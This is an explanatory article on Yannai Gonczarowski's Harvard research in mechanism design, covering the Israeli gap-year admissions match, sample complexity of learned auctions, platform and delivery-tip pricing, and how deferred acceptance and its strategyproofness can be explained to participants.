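# Yannai Gonczarowski's research on mechanism design and AI at Harvard

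## Gonczarowski's post at Harvard and the ideas his research uses

Yannai A. Gonczarowski is an economist and computer scientist at Harvard University, where he is an assistant professor in the departments for both subjects. He is the first member of Harvard's faculty with appointments in both departments, according to the Harvard Department of Economics profile *Yannai A. Gonczarowski*. He works on mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies the rules of auctions, school admissions and other markets. In recent years he has also run experiments on how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) behave when they make economic decisions.

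He took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Sergiu Hart, a game theorist, and Noam Nisan, a computer scientist. He also trained as an opera singer and spent six years as a software engineer at Google. After a brief postdoctoral fellowship at Tel Aviv University and a post at Microsoft Research New England, he moved to Harvard in the autumn of 2021. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, announced the appointment in *Seven join Harvard computer science faculty*, and The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported it that October. He spent the academic year 2025–26 on leave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science laboratory and business school. In August 2026 the Harvard Department of Economics still listed him on its *Faculty* page as an assistant professor of economics and computer science. He still works with Hart, whose slides *Overbidding*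 (2026) present a joint project about a seller who does not know how much the one buyer values the goods.

On his homepage, *Yannai A. Gonczarowski*, Gonczarowski calls his work "computer-science-inspired economics", meaning that he uses the "approaches, aesthetics, and techniques" of computer science to learn about economics. Harvard SEAS, in its *Course Listing* entry for a course called Economics and Computation, describes ideas moving in both directions. Worst-case analysis and approximation algorithms give a new view of economic theory, while economics helps with questions in computer science and artificial intelligence. Gonczarowski's label fits the first direction. Computer scientists ask how much data a procedure needs and how complicated its description has to be. Similarly, Gonczarowski has asked how many past bids a seller must see before she can design a nearly optimal auction,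 and how to describe a matching procedure so that participants can see for themselves that they gain nothing by lying. His work on language models partly follows the second direction, applying economic ideas to the study of AI systems.

At Harvard he belongs to the EconCS group, which combines economics and computer science. The group lists four other professors: Yiling Chen, Milind Tambe, David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia. Parkes, an expert in using machine learning to design markets and auctions, became dean of the engineering school in October 2023, according to Harvard Magazine's *Parkes Named Harvard Engineering and Applied Sciences Dean* (2023). He began teaching the course Economics and Computation in 2011. Procaccia teaches it now, and the syllabus in his opening lecture, *Overview* (2026), covers topics as varied as voting rules, cake cutting and kidney exchange. Gonczarowski's student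 Sara Fish, a doctoral candidate in applied mathematics, has studied how language models behave strategically when they set prices and how they might assist democratic processes, according to the Kempner Institute's profile *Sara Fish*.

### Mechanisms and honest reports

Gonczarowski teaches an undergraduate course on incentives, whose description includes the puzzle of why a student would ever rank high schools in an order other than her true one. The reason is the mechanism, the rule that turns what participants report into an outcome. Under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, each school fills its seats with applicants who ranked it first before considering those who ranked it second. A student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find that her second choice is already full, so she does better to rank the safer school first.

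A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins, but the price she would pay depends only on the other bids. If she values a painting at $100, she can't do better than bidding $100, because she then wins whenever the price is below $100 and loses whenever it is above.

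### Deferred acceptance

In a school match, nobody pays, and the schools have preferences too. Two parties form a blocking pair if they both prefer each other to the partners the matching gives them. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody has a partner they find unacceptable. Stability matters most where the institutions are independent, because a blocking pair has a reason to ignore the official result and arrange their own match.

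David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure in 1962 that always finds a stable matching in the simple case where each school ranks individual applicants and has a fixed number of seats. It goes by the name of deferred acceptance. Applicants apply down their lists, and each school holds on to the best applicants it has seen so far and rejects the rest. No acceptance is final until the rejections stop. Take three applicants and three schools with one seat each:

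| Applicant | Ranking | School | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | A, C, B | B | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | B, A, C | C | 2, 1, 3 |

In the first round, applicants 1 and 2 both apply to school A, and applicant 3 applies to B. School A prefers 1 to 2, so it holds 1 and rejects 2. School B holds 3. In the second round, applicant 2 applies to C, the next school on her list, which has an empty seat and holds her. No one is rejected in this round, so the procedure stops with 1 at A, 2 at C and 3 at B.

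Applicants 1 and 3 have their first choices. Applicant 2 would rather be at A, but A prefers the applicant it has. So there is no blocking pair.

Applicant 2 could not have done better by lying, either. If she had listed only A, she would have ended up with no school. Lester Dubins and David Freedman (1981) and Alvin Roth (1982) proved that, in general, deferred acceptance is strategyproof for applicants with rankings like these. This is because applying to a school high on her list doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at the schools below it. If that school rejects her, the next one considers her on the same terms as if she had applied there first, because its earlier acceptances are only tentative.

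The schools have no such guarantee. Suppose A falsely reports the order 3, 2, 1. It then holds 2 and rejects 1, who applies to B. B drops 3, who applies to A, and A drops 2, who goes to C. A ends up with its true favourite, applicant 3, instead of applicant 1, whom it would have got by reporting truthfully. The new matching (1 at B, 2 at C, 3 at A) is also stable with respect to the true preferences. It gives every school its first choice, but applicants 1 and 3 are worse off than before.

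### The match for Israeli gap-year programmes

Gonczarowski, Lior Kovalio, Noam Nisan and Assaf Romm used deferred acceptance in a national admissions system they designed and ran for the Israeli *mechinot*, academies where school leavers spend a year studying and volunteering before military service. *Matching for the Israeli "Mechinot" Gap-Year Programs* (Gonczarowski, Kovalio and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and its first three years.

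Before 2018, each academy admitted candidates one at a time as they visited between October and January. It had to know whether one candidate was coming before it could decide on the next, so it made offers that lapsed within days. Candidates often had to answer before they had seen the other academies. In 2017 the four researchers proposed a central match to the academies' joint council. Candidates still visited as before, but nobody accepted or rejected anyone during the season. In January each candidate ranked the academies she had visited, each academy filled in a spreadsheet, and a computer matched candidates to academies. The religious academies, whose circumstances differ, and a few small academies did not take part in this first match.

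Diversity was the hard part. Most academies see bringing together people from across Israeli society as part of their mission, so whether they want a candidate depends on who else is coming. An academy cannot express that with a plain ranking. The spreadsheet therefore let each academy define populations (by sex, religiousness, home region, school, minority group or anything else it cared about) and give each one a strict maximum quota, a soft minimum target or both.

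The computer processed each spreadsheet in two passes. It first went down the academy's ranking and took every candidate from a population still short of its target, unless doing so broke a quota. It then went down the ranking again and filled the remaining places with anyone who broke no quota. A candidate who helped with three targets got no more priority than one who helped with only one, because the designers wanted to prevent a few people who fit several categories from using up the places meant for many.

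With preferences this rich, the classical guarantees can fail. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that deferred acceptance still gives a stable matching and is strategyproof for candidates if any two of an academy's populations are nested or disjoint and the populations with minimum targets are all disjoint. Real populations violate this condition because a region and a religious group usually overlap in part.

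In their counterexample, an academy comes to prefer a candidate it has already rejected. The academy ranks candidates *c*, *d* and *e* in that order. It wants at least one of the three, at most one of *d* and *e*, and at least one member of a population that contains only *e*. If *d* and *e* apply first, the academy takes *d*, who ranks higher and meets the first target, and rejects *e* because of the quota. Later *c* applies and meets the first target alone. The academy then no longer needs *d* for any target, but *e* would meet one, so it would rather have *e*. Some markets of this kind have no stable matching.

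So the designers settled for less than full strategyproofness and asked which lies people were actually considering. In conversations, candidates and parents described two. Some thought of leaving lower choices off the list, fearing that the system would send them there when they could have had something better. Others knew that an academy was certain to take them and worried that they would lose the place unless they ranked it first. The paper proves that neither trick can ever benefit a candidate under deferred acceptance, whatever the populations look like.

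The system they ran, however, had an extra final stage that moved candidates into places they preferred when this displaced nobody. With that stage, the first of the two guarantees doesn't always hold, and the designers could construct an example where it fails. They kept the stage because they thought no candidate would have enough information to exploit it, which is plausible but unproven. In a survey after the first match, 92% of candidates said they had ranked truthfully.

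The results for the first three years follow. The count of blocking pairs excludes one pair in 2018 that arose only from random tie-breaking.

| Year | Programmes | Places | Candidates who ranked | Matched | First choice, among the matched | Blocking pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35 | 1,760 | 2,580 | 1,607 | 85% | 9 |
| 2019 | 39 | 2,067 | 2,842 | 1,801 | 86% | 9 |
| 2020 | 42 | 2,329 | 3,117 | 1,937 | 84% | 5 |

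The first-choice figures overstate how well candidates did because they leave out everyone who was not matched. Of all the candidates who submitted a ranking in 2018, a little over half got their first choice and nearly two in five had no place when the match ended. No mechanism could have fixed the shortage of places.

The stability result is more impressive. All nine blocking pairs in 2018 involved one academy, which had asked for at least 20 people from a certain kind of area and got 19. Adding any one of the nine candidates in those pairs would have met the target and removed the other eight pairs. On the same data, the Boston mechanism would have produced 147 blocking pairs without matching more people. Deferred acceptance needed repair stages to achieve this stability. In 2020 it left 53 blocking pairs, which two repair stages (the one from 2018 and another that the designers added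 in 2019) reduced to five.

All these counts depend on the spreadsheets. If the two-pass reading distorted an academy's preferences, a matching could be stable according to the spreadsheets even though the academy preferred someone else. Gonczarowski and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that academies made no serious attempt to get around the match, which is indirect evidence but matters in practice. The evidence that the system improved on the old one is weaker, mainly the academies' satisfaction and the joint council's decision to keep using it.

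Misunderstandings caused some of the worst problems. In 2018 many academies set a minimum target for men and another for women, each equal to the quota. Almost every candidate then counted towards an unmet target, which would have eliminated the preference for minorities if the designers had not intervened manually. Academies also told candidates "we ranked you first" after giving the rank of 1 to more people than they could take. One in ten unplaced candidates said their favourite academy had promised them a place. For 2019 the designers added a "0-priority" rank that guaranteed a place to any candidate who received it and wanted the place, even over quota. The academies also agreed to open their correspondence about rankings with one of three standard messages, and only candidates with the new rank could receive the one that promised a place. Candidates' feedback improved markedly from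 that year on.

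## Proofs about auctions learned from data and about online platforms

The Israeli match used rankings that candidates and academies had already submitted, but a seller who posts a price before the next buyer arrives has at best a record of what earlier buyers were willing to pay. Economists traditionally assumed that the seller knows the distribution of buyers' values, and Roger Myerson used that assumption in 1981 to derive the revenue-maximising auction for a single item. In his early work, Gonczarowski drops the assumption and studies sample complexity, the number of past values a seller needs to find a nearly optimal auction.

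### Choosing a price from past values

The obvious way to set a price from a sample of earlier buyers' valuations is empirical revenue maximisation, which picks the price that would have earned the most from those buyers. If four earlier buyers valued the good at 1, 4, 5 and 10, the method picks a price of 4, because three of them would have bought at that price, for a total of 12.

| Price | Buyers who would pay it | Revenue per buyer |
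|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1 of 4 | 2.50 |

The best price is 4. If the 10 were a 20, a price of 20 would have earned 5 per buyer in the sample, so the method would raise the price from 4 to 20 because of one buyer. If only one buyer in a hundred would pay 20, the new price earns 0.20 per buyer. This is called overfitting, because the price fits the sample but earns little from other buyers.

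A larger sample solves the problem if values have a known upper limit. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1. The revenue from a price is the price times the share of buyers willing to pay it. If the sample gets that share right to within 0.05 at every price, its revenue estimates are also right to within 0.05, because no price exceeds 1. At worst, the sample overestimates revenue at the chosen price by 0.05 and underestimates it at the best price by 0.05, so the seller earns at most 0.1 less than the best price would bring. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that a sample of *n* independent values has an error above *t* at some price is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). Setting *t* to 0.05 and this bound to 5% gives *n* = 738.

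The upper limit matters because samples can miss rare, high values. If one buyer in a million would pay a million and the rest would pay nothing, the best price earns an average of 1 per buyer, but 738 samples will almost certainly all be zeros. When values have no upper limit, theorists usually assume that the distribution is regular. This means that revenue, plotted against the share of buyers who would pay each price, forms a concave curve, one that never bends upwards.

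With only one sample, the method charges the sampled value, and average revenue equals the area under the revenue curve. Under regularity this curve is concave, so it covers at least the area of a triangle with the same peak, and the seller gets at least half the optimal revenue. In *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues (2018) asked whether a second sample improves this guarantee.

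For some distributions, using a second sample this way lowers average revenue. Suppose a share 1/*p* of buyers value the good at *p* or more, for every *p* from 1 to 10, and the top tenth have values bunched just above 10. Every price from 1 to 10 earns 1 per buyer, while a price inside the bunch loses some of the buyers there and earns 1/2 on average. A single sample lands in the bunch one time in ten, so average revenue is 0.95. With two samples, the method charges the higher value whenever it is at least twice the lower. In 16% of cases, one sample lies in the bunch and the other below 5, so the seller charges the price in the bunch. In another 1% of cases, both samples land in the bunch, and average revenue falls to about 0.917 overall.

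Still, Babaioff and colleagues proved that two samples slightly improve the guarantee across all regular distributions, to more than 0.509 of the optimum. Their proof treats three cases separately. When both samples lie above the ideal price, or both lie below it, the method earns more than half the optimum on average. When one lies on each side, the proof can guarantee only slightly less than half, but the gains in the other two cases make up for the shortfall. The argument was so intricate that they could not extend it to three samples. Constantinos Daskalakis and Manolis Zampetakis raised the two-sample guarantee to 0.558 in 2020.

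### Many bidders, many items

With several bidders, the seller has to learn a whole auction. Myerson's optimal auction converts each bid into a score, using a formula based on that bidder's distribution of values. The bidder with the highest score wins, unless all scores are negative, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Earlier researchers had found fast ways to learn such an auction when the distributions were regular or when all bidders shared the same one. *Efficient Empirical Revenue Maximization in Single-Parameter Auction Environments* (Gonczarowski and Nisan, 2016) extended this to distributions that may be irregular and differ between bidders, as long as values are independent and lie between 0 and a known limit *H*.

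Their algorithm computes Myerson's auction for the sample and then rounds it, so that it treats all bids within an interval of width ε alike. A rounded auction is just a priority list. For example:

1. Bidder 1 wins if she bids at least 8.
2. Otherwise bidder 2 wins if he bids at least 5.
3. Otherwise bidder 1 wins if she bids at least 6.
4. Otherwise nobody wins.

This list also shows how careless rounding can lose a lot of revenue. If bidder 1 bids 9, she pays 6 when bidder 2 bids 4.9, but 8 when he bids 5, so a small change in one bid can greatly change another bidder's payment. Gonczarowski and Nisan proved that choosing the representative value for each interval at random, in proportion to how often values occur there, keeps the expected loss below ε. Some fixed choice must then do at least as well, and they gave a fast procedure for finding a good enough one on the sample.

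There are only finitely many priority lists, and for any single list, the chance that the sample gives a poor estimate of its revenue shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. A sample of moderate size therefore gives accurate estimates for all the lists at once, so the list with the highest estimated revenue is close to the best. For *n* bidders, the seller comes within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ. The number of samples and the running time needed are both polynomial in *H*, *n*, 1/ε and log(1/δ), meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of these quantities. The result extends to other "single-parameter" settings, in which one number describes what each bidder wants, such as the sale of ranked advertising slots or a public project that benefits everyone or no one.

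Proofs are much harder for auctions of several different items, because nobody has a usable description of the optimal auction. Even with one bidder, the optimal auction may have to sell lottery tickets or offer infinitely many options. In *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018; Journal of the ACM, 2021), Gonczarowski and Weinberg used a method that needs no such description. Their procedure rounds the sampled values down to multiples of ε, finds the best auction for the rounded sample and runs that auction on rounded bids. They counted the possible rounded samples rather than the auctions of a certain form. *S* samples for each of *n* bidders and *m* items give at most (*S* + 1)^(*nm*⌈*H*/ε⌉) rounded samples, each of which leads to one auction. Since *S* appears only in the base, extra samples improve accuracy faster than they add auctions to check.

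In exchange for this generality, the learned auction is only approximately incentive compatible rather than strategyproof. If the others bid truthfully, a bidder can gain at most a small amount, on average over their values, by misreporting. For a single bidder, Gonczarowski and Weinberg could make truthful bidding exactly optimal by cutting every price by the same small percentage. More expensive options then get larger discounts, so the bidder has no reason to switch to a much cheaper one. For several bidders, the known method for removing the remaining incentive to misreport needs exponentially many samples, and they left open whether fewer would suffice.

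Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need from each distribution is

*n*²*m*²*L*²*H*²/ε² × (log(1/δ) + *nmH*/ε),

where *L* limits how strongly a bidder's value for an outcome responds to her value for one item (it is 1 if she simply adds up the values of the items she wins). Here ε is the width of the rounding grid. The revenue shortfall can be as large as (*n* + 2)*m*ε + 2*nm*√(7*LH*ε), so a small loss requires a very fine grid. For two bidders and two items with values between 0 and 1, the explicit version of the bound calls for around 10¹⁸ samples to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. The true requirement may be far lower, since the proof favours generality over tight numbers, but "polynomially many" is clearly no promise that a real seller has enough data.

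A seller with enough data may also lack a fast algorithm for finding a good auction. For one item, Myerson's formula lets a computer quickly find the best auction for the sample. For many items, no one knows how to do that step in polynomial time, even for a seller who knows the distributions exactly. Gonczarowski and Weinberg assume a device that does it. Their theorem shows that lack of data is not the obstacle, and that a fast algorithm for known distributions would immediately give a fast way to learn an auction from samples.

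All these proofs assume independent samples from the same distribution as future buyers' values. A change in fashion or a recession breaks that assumption. Correlation between the items also breaks it, and can raise the number of samples needed from polynomial to exponential even with one bidder. The proofs also assume that past buyers reported their values honestly. In the example with four buyers, if the buyer with value 20 expects to come back, she can report 10 and lower the price she faces next time from 20 to 4. An auction that is strategyproof in a single sale can therefore still give regular customers a reason to lie if the seller learns from their bids.

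### Platforms that introduce buyers to sellers

Gonczarowski has also worked with David Parkes, his colleague in the EconCS group, and Gary Qiurui Ma on markets where a platform acts as an intermediary. The first of two papers, *Disrupting Bipartite Trading Networks* (D'Amico-Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), models buyers who each want one item and sellers who each have one. Some buyers and sellers already know each other, and the platform introduces others. The market then settles at prices where every buyer gets her favourite affordable option and unsold items cost nothing. If several sets of prices meet these conditions, the model uses the highest. The platform earns a fixed percentage of the price of every trade it made possible.

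Introducing more buyers and sellers to each other can reduce revenue. In one example, three buyers and three sellers are all strangers. Buyer 1 values only item 1, at 1. Buyer 2 values items 1 and 2 at 2 each, and buyer 3 values items 2 and 3 at 3 each. If the platform introduces everyone to everyone, each item sells for 1, for a total of 3, because a seller's price equals the total value the market would lose without her. Without seller 3, for instance, buyer 3 would take item 2, buyer 2 would take item 1, and only buyer 1's value of 1 would be lost. If the platform instead introduces each buyer only to the seller with the same number, nobody has an alternative, so the items sell for 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6.

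The platform can easily choose which buyers and sellers to introduce when they are all strangers, but existing acquaintances make the problem hard because each new introduction can change the prices of other trades. D'Amico-Wong and colleagues proved that finding the best set of introductions is NP-hard, even if every buyer knows at most two sellers and values all the items she wants equally. They showed how to turn a logical formula into a market whose revenue reaches a certain level exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. A fast method for every such market would therefore also solve the famously difficult problem of deciding whether such an assignment exists.

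A simple procedure still gives a decent guarantee. It starts with a set of *k* introductions that would raise the total value of trade by Δ*W*, repeatedly drops the introduction that earns least, and keeps whichever set along the way earned most. Dropping an introduction lowers the total value of trade by no more than the price of the trade it led to, so dropping low earners loses little value. The trades in the best set are worth at least Δ*W* divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, a sum that grows only logarithmically and is about 7.5 for a thousand introductions. In some markets no method can do better.

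The same argument shows that when a platform maximises its own revenue, total value falls short of the optimum by at most a logarithmic factor. In the worst example that D'Amico-Wong and colleagues found, nearly half the possible value is lost, and they conjecture that this is the worst case. No value is lost if buyers regard all items as interchangeable. These results assume that the platform knows every buyer's values and acquaintances, and that sellers never take a trade elsewhere to avoid the fee. Real sellers can do that, and the model cannot show how much it would change the results.

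### Tips on delivery platforms

The second paper, *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (Gonczarowski, Ma and Parkes, 2025), adds couriers. On services such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, customers choose a tip before delivery, and couriers usually see the pay on offer, including the tip, before accepting an order. The paper models this tip as part of the price system. The platform sets one price per store and one rate of pay per order, and may subsidise deliveries. In equilibrium, every buyer and courier gets the best available option, stores that sell nothing have a price of zero, and orders that nobody delivers carry no pay.

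Without tips, such an equilibrium may not exist when couriers are scarce. Suppose two buyers each value a delivery from either of two stores at 1, and the only courier can make one trip at no cost. At least one store sells nothing, so its price is zero, and the buyer without a delivery wants to order from it. With tips, the platform can charge buyer 1 a price of 1 and pay the courier 4 for her order. Buyer 2 would have to tip 4 to get him to deliver to her instead, more than the delivery is worth to her, so she does not order. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists with tips. Without tips, they could guarantee one only if there are at least as many couriers as buyers or as stores, whichever is fewer.

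Tips can also prevent wasteful deliveries. In another example, two buyers value the only store's product at 3 and 10, but delivery to the second costs at least 11. Without tips, the price has to be high enough to deter the first buyer, so the second one orders and the trade destroys value. With tips, the platform can set a low price and leave the second buyer to cover her own delivery, which she declines to do. However, the wasteful outcome remains an equilibrium even with tips.

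This works even if nobody pays a tip, because what matters is the tip a buyer would have to offer for a different order. For any equilibrium with tips, there is an equivalent one in which the platform adds the tip to the price and to the courier's pay, and buyers tip nothing. Real platforms are very different. In 2022, food couriers in Boston, Chicago and Seattle netted an average of $0.48 an hour without tips and $9.87 with them, according to figures that Gonczarowski and colleagues reproduce. The theorem shows that a zero-tip equilibrium is possible, but not that a company would choose to fund one.

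Even with tips, some markets have only inefficient equilibria, and computing the best equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Neither problem arises if each buyer wants only one store, or if each delivery cost is the sum of a cost for the trip from store to buyer and a cost for either the courier's trip to the store or the courier's trip home.

British Columbia offers a possible test of whether actual platforms come close to market-clearing prices. After the province guaranteed couriers a minimum wage in 2024, Uber Eats stopped showing them the tip when they accept an order, which in the model amounts to having no tips. If the theory describes the market well, more orders should go undelivered when couriers are scarce. However, the wage guarantee also changed couriers' incentives, and its effect would be hard to separate from the effect of hiding tips.

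## Explaining matching mechanisms: proofs and a laboratory experiment

The proofs about auctions and platforms assume that people do whatever serves them best, but many applicants don't do so in matches that use deferred acceptance (DA). Organisers tell them that ranking honestly is in their interest, yet researchers have found misreporting in laboratory experiments, surveys and the records of real admissions systems. Gonczarowski first proved a limit on how obvious a designer can make it that honesty is in applicants' interest. He later looked for better explanations of how matching works and tested them on people.

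### Obvious strategyproofness

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li offered a reason why people trust some strategyproof mechanisms more than others. In a sealed second-price auction, the bidder who values a painting at $100 may lose and gain nothing if she bids $100. If she bids $90, she may win and pay only $10. The second outcome is better because the others bid less, and she would also have paid $10 had she bid $100. To see that the lower bid didn't help, she has to compare her bids separately for each set of bids the others might make.

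In an ascending auction, she doesn't have to do that work. If she quits when the price is $60, she gets nothing, and if she stays in until $100, she can't do worse than that. Li called a mechanism obviously strategyproof if, whenever honest play and a deviation first differ, the worst outcome from playing honestly is at least as good as the best outcome from deviating.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that no stable mechanism has this property in general, however it puts its questions to applicants. Their proof uses three applicants and three schools. Each applicant has one of two possible rankings:

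| Applicant | Possible rankings | School | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z, Y, X or Y, X, Z | X | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | X, Z, Y or Z, Y, X | Y | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | Y, X, Z or X, Z, Y | Z | 3, 1, 2 |

DA with applicants proposing is the only stable mechanism that is strategyproof for applicants, so the proof only has to cover its results. In any version of it, some applicant must be the first to report her ranking. The example is symmetric, so suppose this is applicant 1, whose true ranking is Y, X, Z. If she answers honestly, and the others turn out to have the rankings Z, Y, X and Y, X, Z, she gets X. She would get Y, which she prefers, by lying if both the others turned out to rank X, Z, Y, so honesty is not obviously best.

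Honesty is still best. With the first pair of rankings, the lie would have got her Z, her last choice, and with the second pair, honesty would also have got her Y. But she can see this only by checking the cases one at a time.

The same problem arises in any larger market where three of the schools rank three of the applicants in this pattern. If priorities are random, a large market almost certainly contains the pattern.

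Acyclical priorities are an exception. Priorities are cyclical if one school ranks some three applicants *a*, *b*, *c* in that order while another ranks *c* above *a*. If all schools share one ranking, for example, there is no cycle, and applicants can choose in that order. In other acyclical cases, at most two remaining applicants have top priority anywhere. Each says whether she comes first at her favourite remaining school. If she does, she gets it at once. If both say no, each wants a school where the other comes first, so both can have their favourites. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses priorities of this kind in tests on language models. Real priorities are rarely acyclical, and Clayton Thomas, then a doctoral student at Princeton, showed in 2021 that DA has an obviously strategyproof version only under highly restrictive priorities.

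Ashlagi and Gonczarowski concluded that there might be no way to describe DA that makes its strategyproofness more apparent. In that case, better explanations might not prevent mistakes, and organisers would have to rely on applicants' trust. But they also noted that people in experiments behaved more honestly when they submitted one application at a time, even though that version of DA is not obviously strategyproof and can have slightly weaker incentives than the usual one. Making each decision smaller seems to help in ways that Li's definition leaves out.

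### Menu descriptions

Gonczarowski later worked with Thomas and Ori Heffetz, an economist at Cornell and the Hebrew University, to revisit the possibility he had doubted. They kept the usual procedure, in which applicants submit a ranking once, and changed only how it was explained.

They started from the menu, the set of outcomes a participant could obtain given everyone else's reports. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when every participant always gets her favourite item on her menu. A menu description first derives a participant's menu from the others' reports and then gives her the item on it that she ranked highest. Since her ranking can't change the menu and an honest ranking gets her the best item on it, she has no reason to lie. The traditional description of DA doesn't provide such a short argument, because it uses an applicant's ranking from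 the start, and that ranking affects who applies where.

For DA, the menu description that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas found works as follows:

1. Leave the applicant out and run DA among everyone else with the roles reversed, so that schools make offers and applicants hold the best offer so far.
2. Put on her menu every school that prefers her to the applicant it now has, or that has an empty seat.
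3. Give her the school on the menu that she ranked highest.

In the example from the introduction, with schools A, B and C, the procedure runs once for each applicant:

| Applicant left out | Result among the others | Her menu | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 at A, 3 at B, C empty | A, B, C | A |
| 2 | 3 at A, 1 at B, C empty | C | C |
| 3 | 1 at A, 2 at C, B empty | A, B | B |

Applicant 2 can now see why she did not get school A. It went to someone with higher priority in a calculation that did not use her ranking, so she could not have got A by submitting a different one.

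Without the reversal in step 1, the menu could include a school that the applicant can't get. Suppose A really ranked the applicants 3, 2, 1, the order it falsely reported in the introduction. Ordinary DA without applicant 2 puts 1 at A and 3 at B. School A prefers applicant 2 to applicant 1, so a menu based on this matching would include A. But if she applies there, she sets off the same chain of rejections as before and loses the place to 3. When schools make the offers, A already has applicant 3, so the procedure correctly leaves A off her menu.

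The drawback is that the intermediate result is fictitious. Applicant 2's calculation puts applicant 3 at A and applicant 1 at B, while in the actual match 1 is at A and 3 is at B. Each applicant gets a valid explanation of her own result, but together the explanations don't show how the match came about.

Top trading cycles (TTC), another strategyproof mechanism, avoids this. Every applicant points to her favourite remaining school, and every school points to the remaining applicant with the highest priority. The pointers must form at least one cycle. The applicants in it get the schools they point to and leave, and the process repeats. In the example, applicant 1 has top priority at B but wants A, and applicant 3 has top priority at A but wants B, so they trade. Applicant 2 then gets C.

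The order in which TTC carries out the trades does not affect the result, so the mechanism can postpone one applicant's turn until no trade is possible without her. At that point every chain of pointers leads to her, so she can have any school that is left, and those schools are her menu. Applicant 2's menu again contains only C. The menu description of TTC is therefore almost the same as the traditional one. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas proved that DA, unlike other common matching mechanisms, has a menu description that must differ substantially from the traditional one.

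### How complicated are the two mechanisms?

By that standard TTC looks simpler, but practitioners have often thought the opposite. When Boston's school district compared the two mechanisms in 2005, it objected to TTC's "behind the scenes mechanized trading" and chose DA. In *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski and Thomas (2022) tried to make this complaint precise. They asked how many bits it takes to record each of four things that someone might want to know about a match. The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and in its first two rows there are *n* applicants and *n* schools.

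| Question | TTC | DA |
|---|---|---|
| How does one applicant's report affect the whole matching? | *n*² | *n*² |
| How does it affect another applicant's menu? | *n*² | *n* |
| What announcement tells every applicant her own match? | schools², or applicants if fewer | schools |
| What announcement also lets applicants check the matching? | applicants | applicants |

Recording everyone's full ranking takes about *n*² bits, so an entry of *n*² means that no summary is much shorter than the raw data. For comparison, Gonczarowski and Thomas looked at serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order. One changed report can move every applicant there too, but a record of about *n* bits captures all the possible effects, whereas TTC and DA both need longer records.

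Under DA, a new applicant can only remove schools from another applicant's menu, and Gonczarowski and Thomas worked out exactly which ones. Under TTC, a new applicant can also make others better off by opening up new trades, and the effects have no compact description.

The result about announcements comes closest to Boston's complaint. If applicants know their own priorities, a district that uses DA can publish one cutoff per school, the lowest priority admitted. Each applicant gets her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she meets. Earlier researchers had found a similar system for TTC, but it needs a cutoff for every pair of schools, because priority at one school can get an applicant into another. Gonczarowski and Thomas proved that no method does much better when there are many applicants. With 50 schools and 10,000 applicants, DA needs 50 cutoffs and TTC needs up to 2,500.

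However, applicants can't use DA's cutoffs to check that the district followed the rules. In the example, the district could announce the other stable matching, which is best for the schools. Every applicant would find her place consistent with the cutoffs, and nobody could tell that applicants 1 and 3 should have had their first choices. A proper check takes at least about one bit per applicant under either mechanism. For DA, this holds only if the priorities are already known; otherwise the check takes about *n*² bits.

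These results support Boston's view on two of the four questions. But they measure message length in bits, and a parent may find a short message baffling or a long one easy to follow.

### Testing descriptions on people

In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) report an experiment to find out what people understand. They ran it in the second half of 2023 with 542 participants: 287 Cornell students who came to a laboratory, and 255 Americans from the online platform Prolific who took part with their cameras on.

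Each participant played ten rounds of DA against three computerised players. They competed for four prizes, which were worth different amounts of money to her. She saw everyone's priorities and what each prize was worth to her, but not the other players' rankings. The researchers chose the values and priorities to make misreporting tempting, for instance by often giving her low priority for her most valuable prize. She could earn up to $9.90 in the rounds (or the same number of pounds on Prolific) and up to 4.50 more for answering questions correctly, on top of a fixed fee.

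All participants played the same game, but before it began the researchers randomly gave each of them one of five explanations, with exercises to match:

- the traditional description of DA, with an interactive tool for working out matches;
- the full menu description of DA, with a similar tool;
- the menu property alone, which told participants that the others' rankings determine a set of obtainable prizes and that they would get the one they ranked highest, but not how to work out the set;
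- a plain-English version of the textbook definition of strategyproofness;
- almost no explanation.

None of the explanations advised participants how to rank the prizes. After the ten rounds, everyone took the same 18-question test on strategyproofness. Thirteen questions were abstract, such as whether a different ranking could have won a certain prize, and five were practical questions about how to earn the most.

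| Explanation | Participants | Worked out a full match at first attempt | Average test score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional DA | 122 | 76% | 56% | 56% |
| Menu description of DA | 102 | 44% | 58% | 50% |
| Menu property alone | 104 | – | 71% | 59% |
| Textbook definition | 103 | – | 62% | 53% |
| Almost none | 111 | – | 54% | 48% |

Three quarters of the people who learned traditional DA could carry it out correctly, yet they understood its strategyproofness no better than people who knew almost nothing about the mechanism. More than half of them got all five practical questions wrong, which is worse than guessing and suggests they firmly believed they should strategise.

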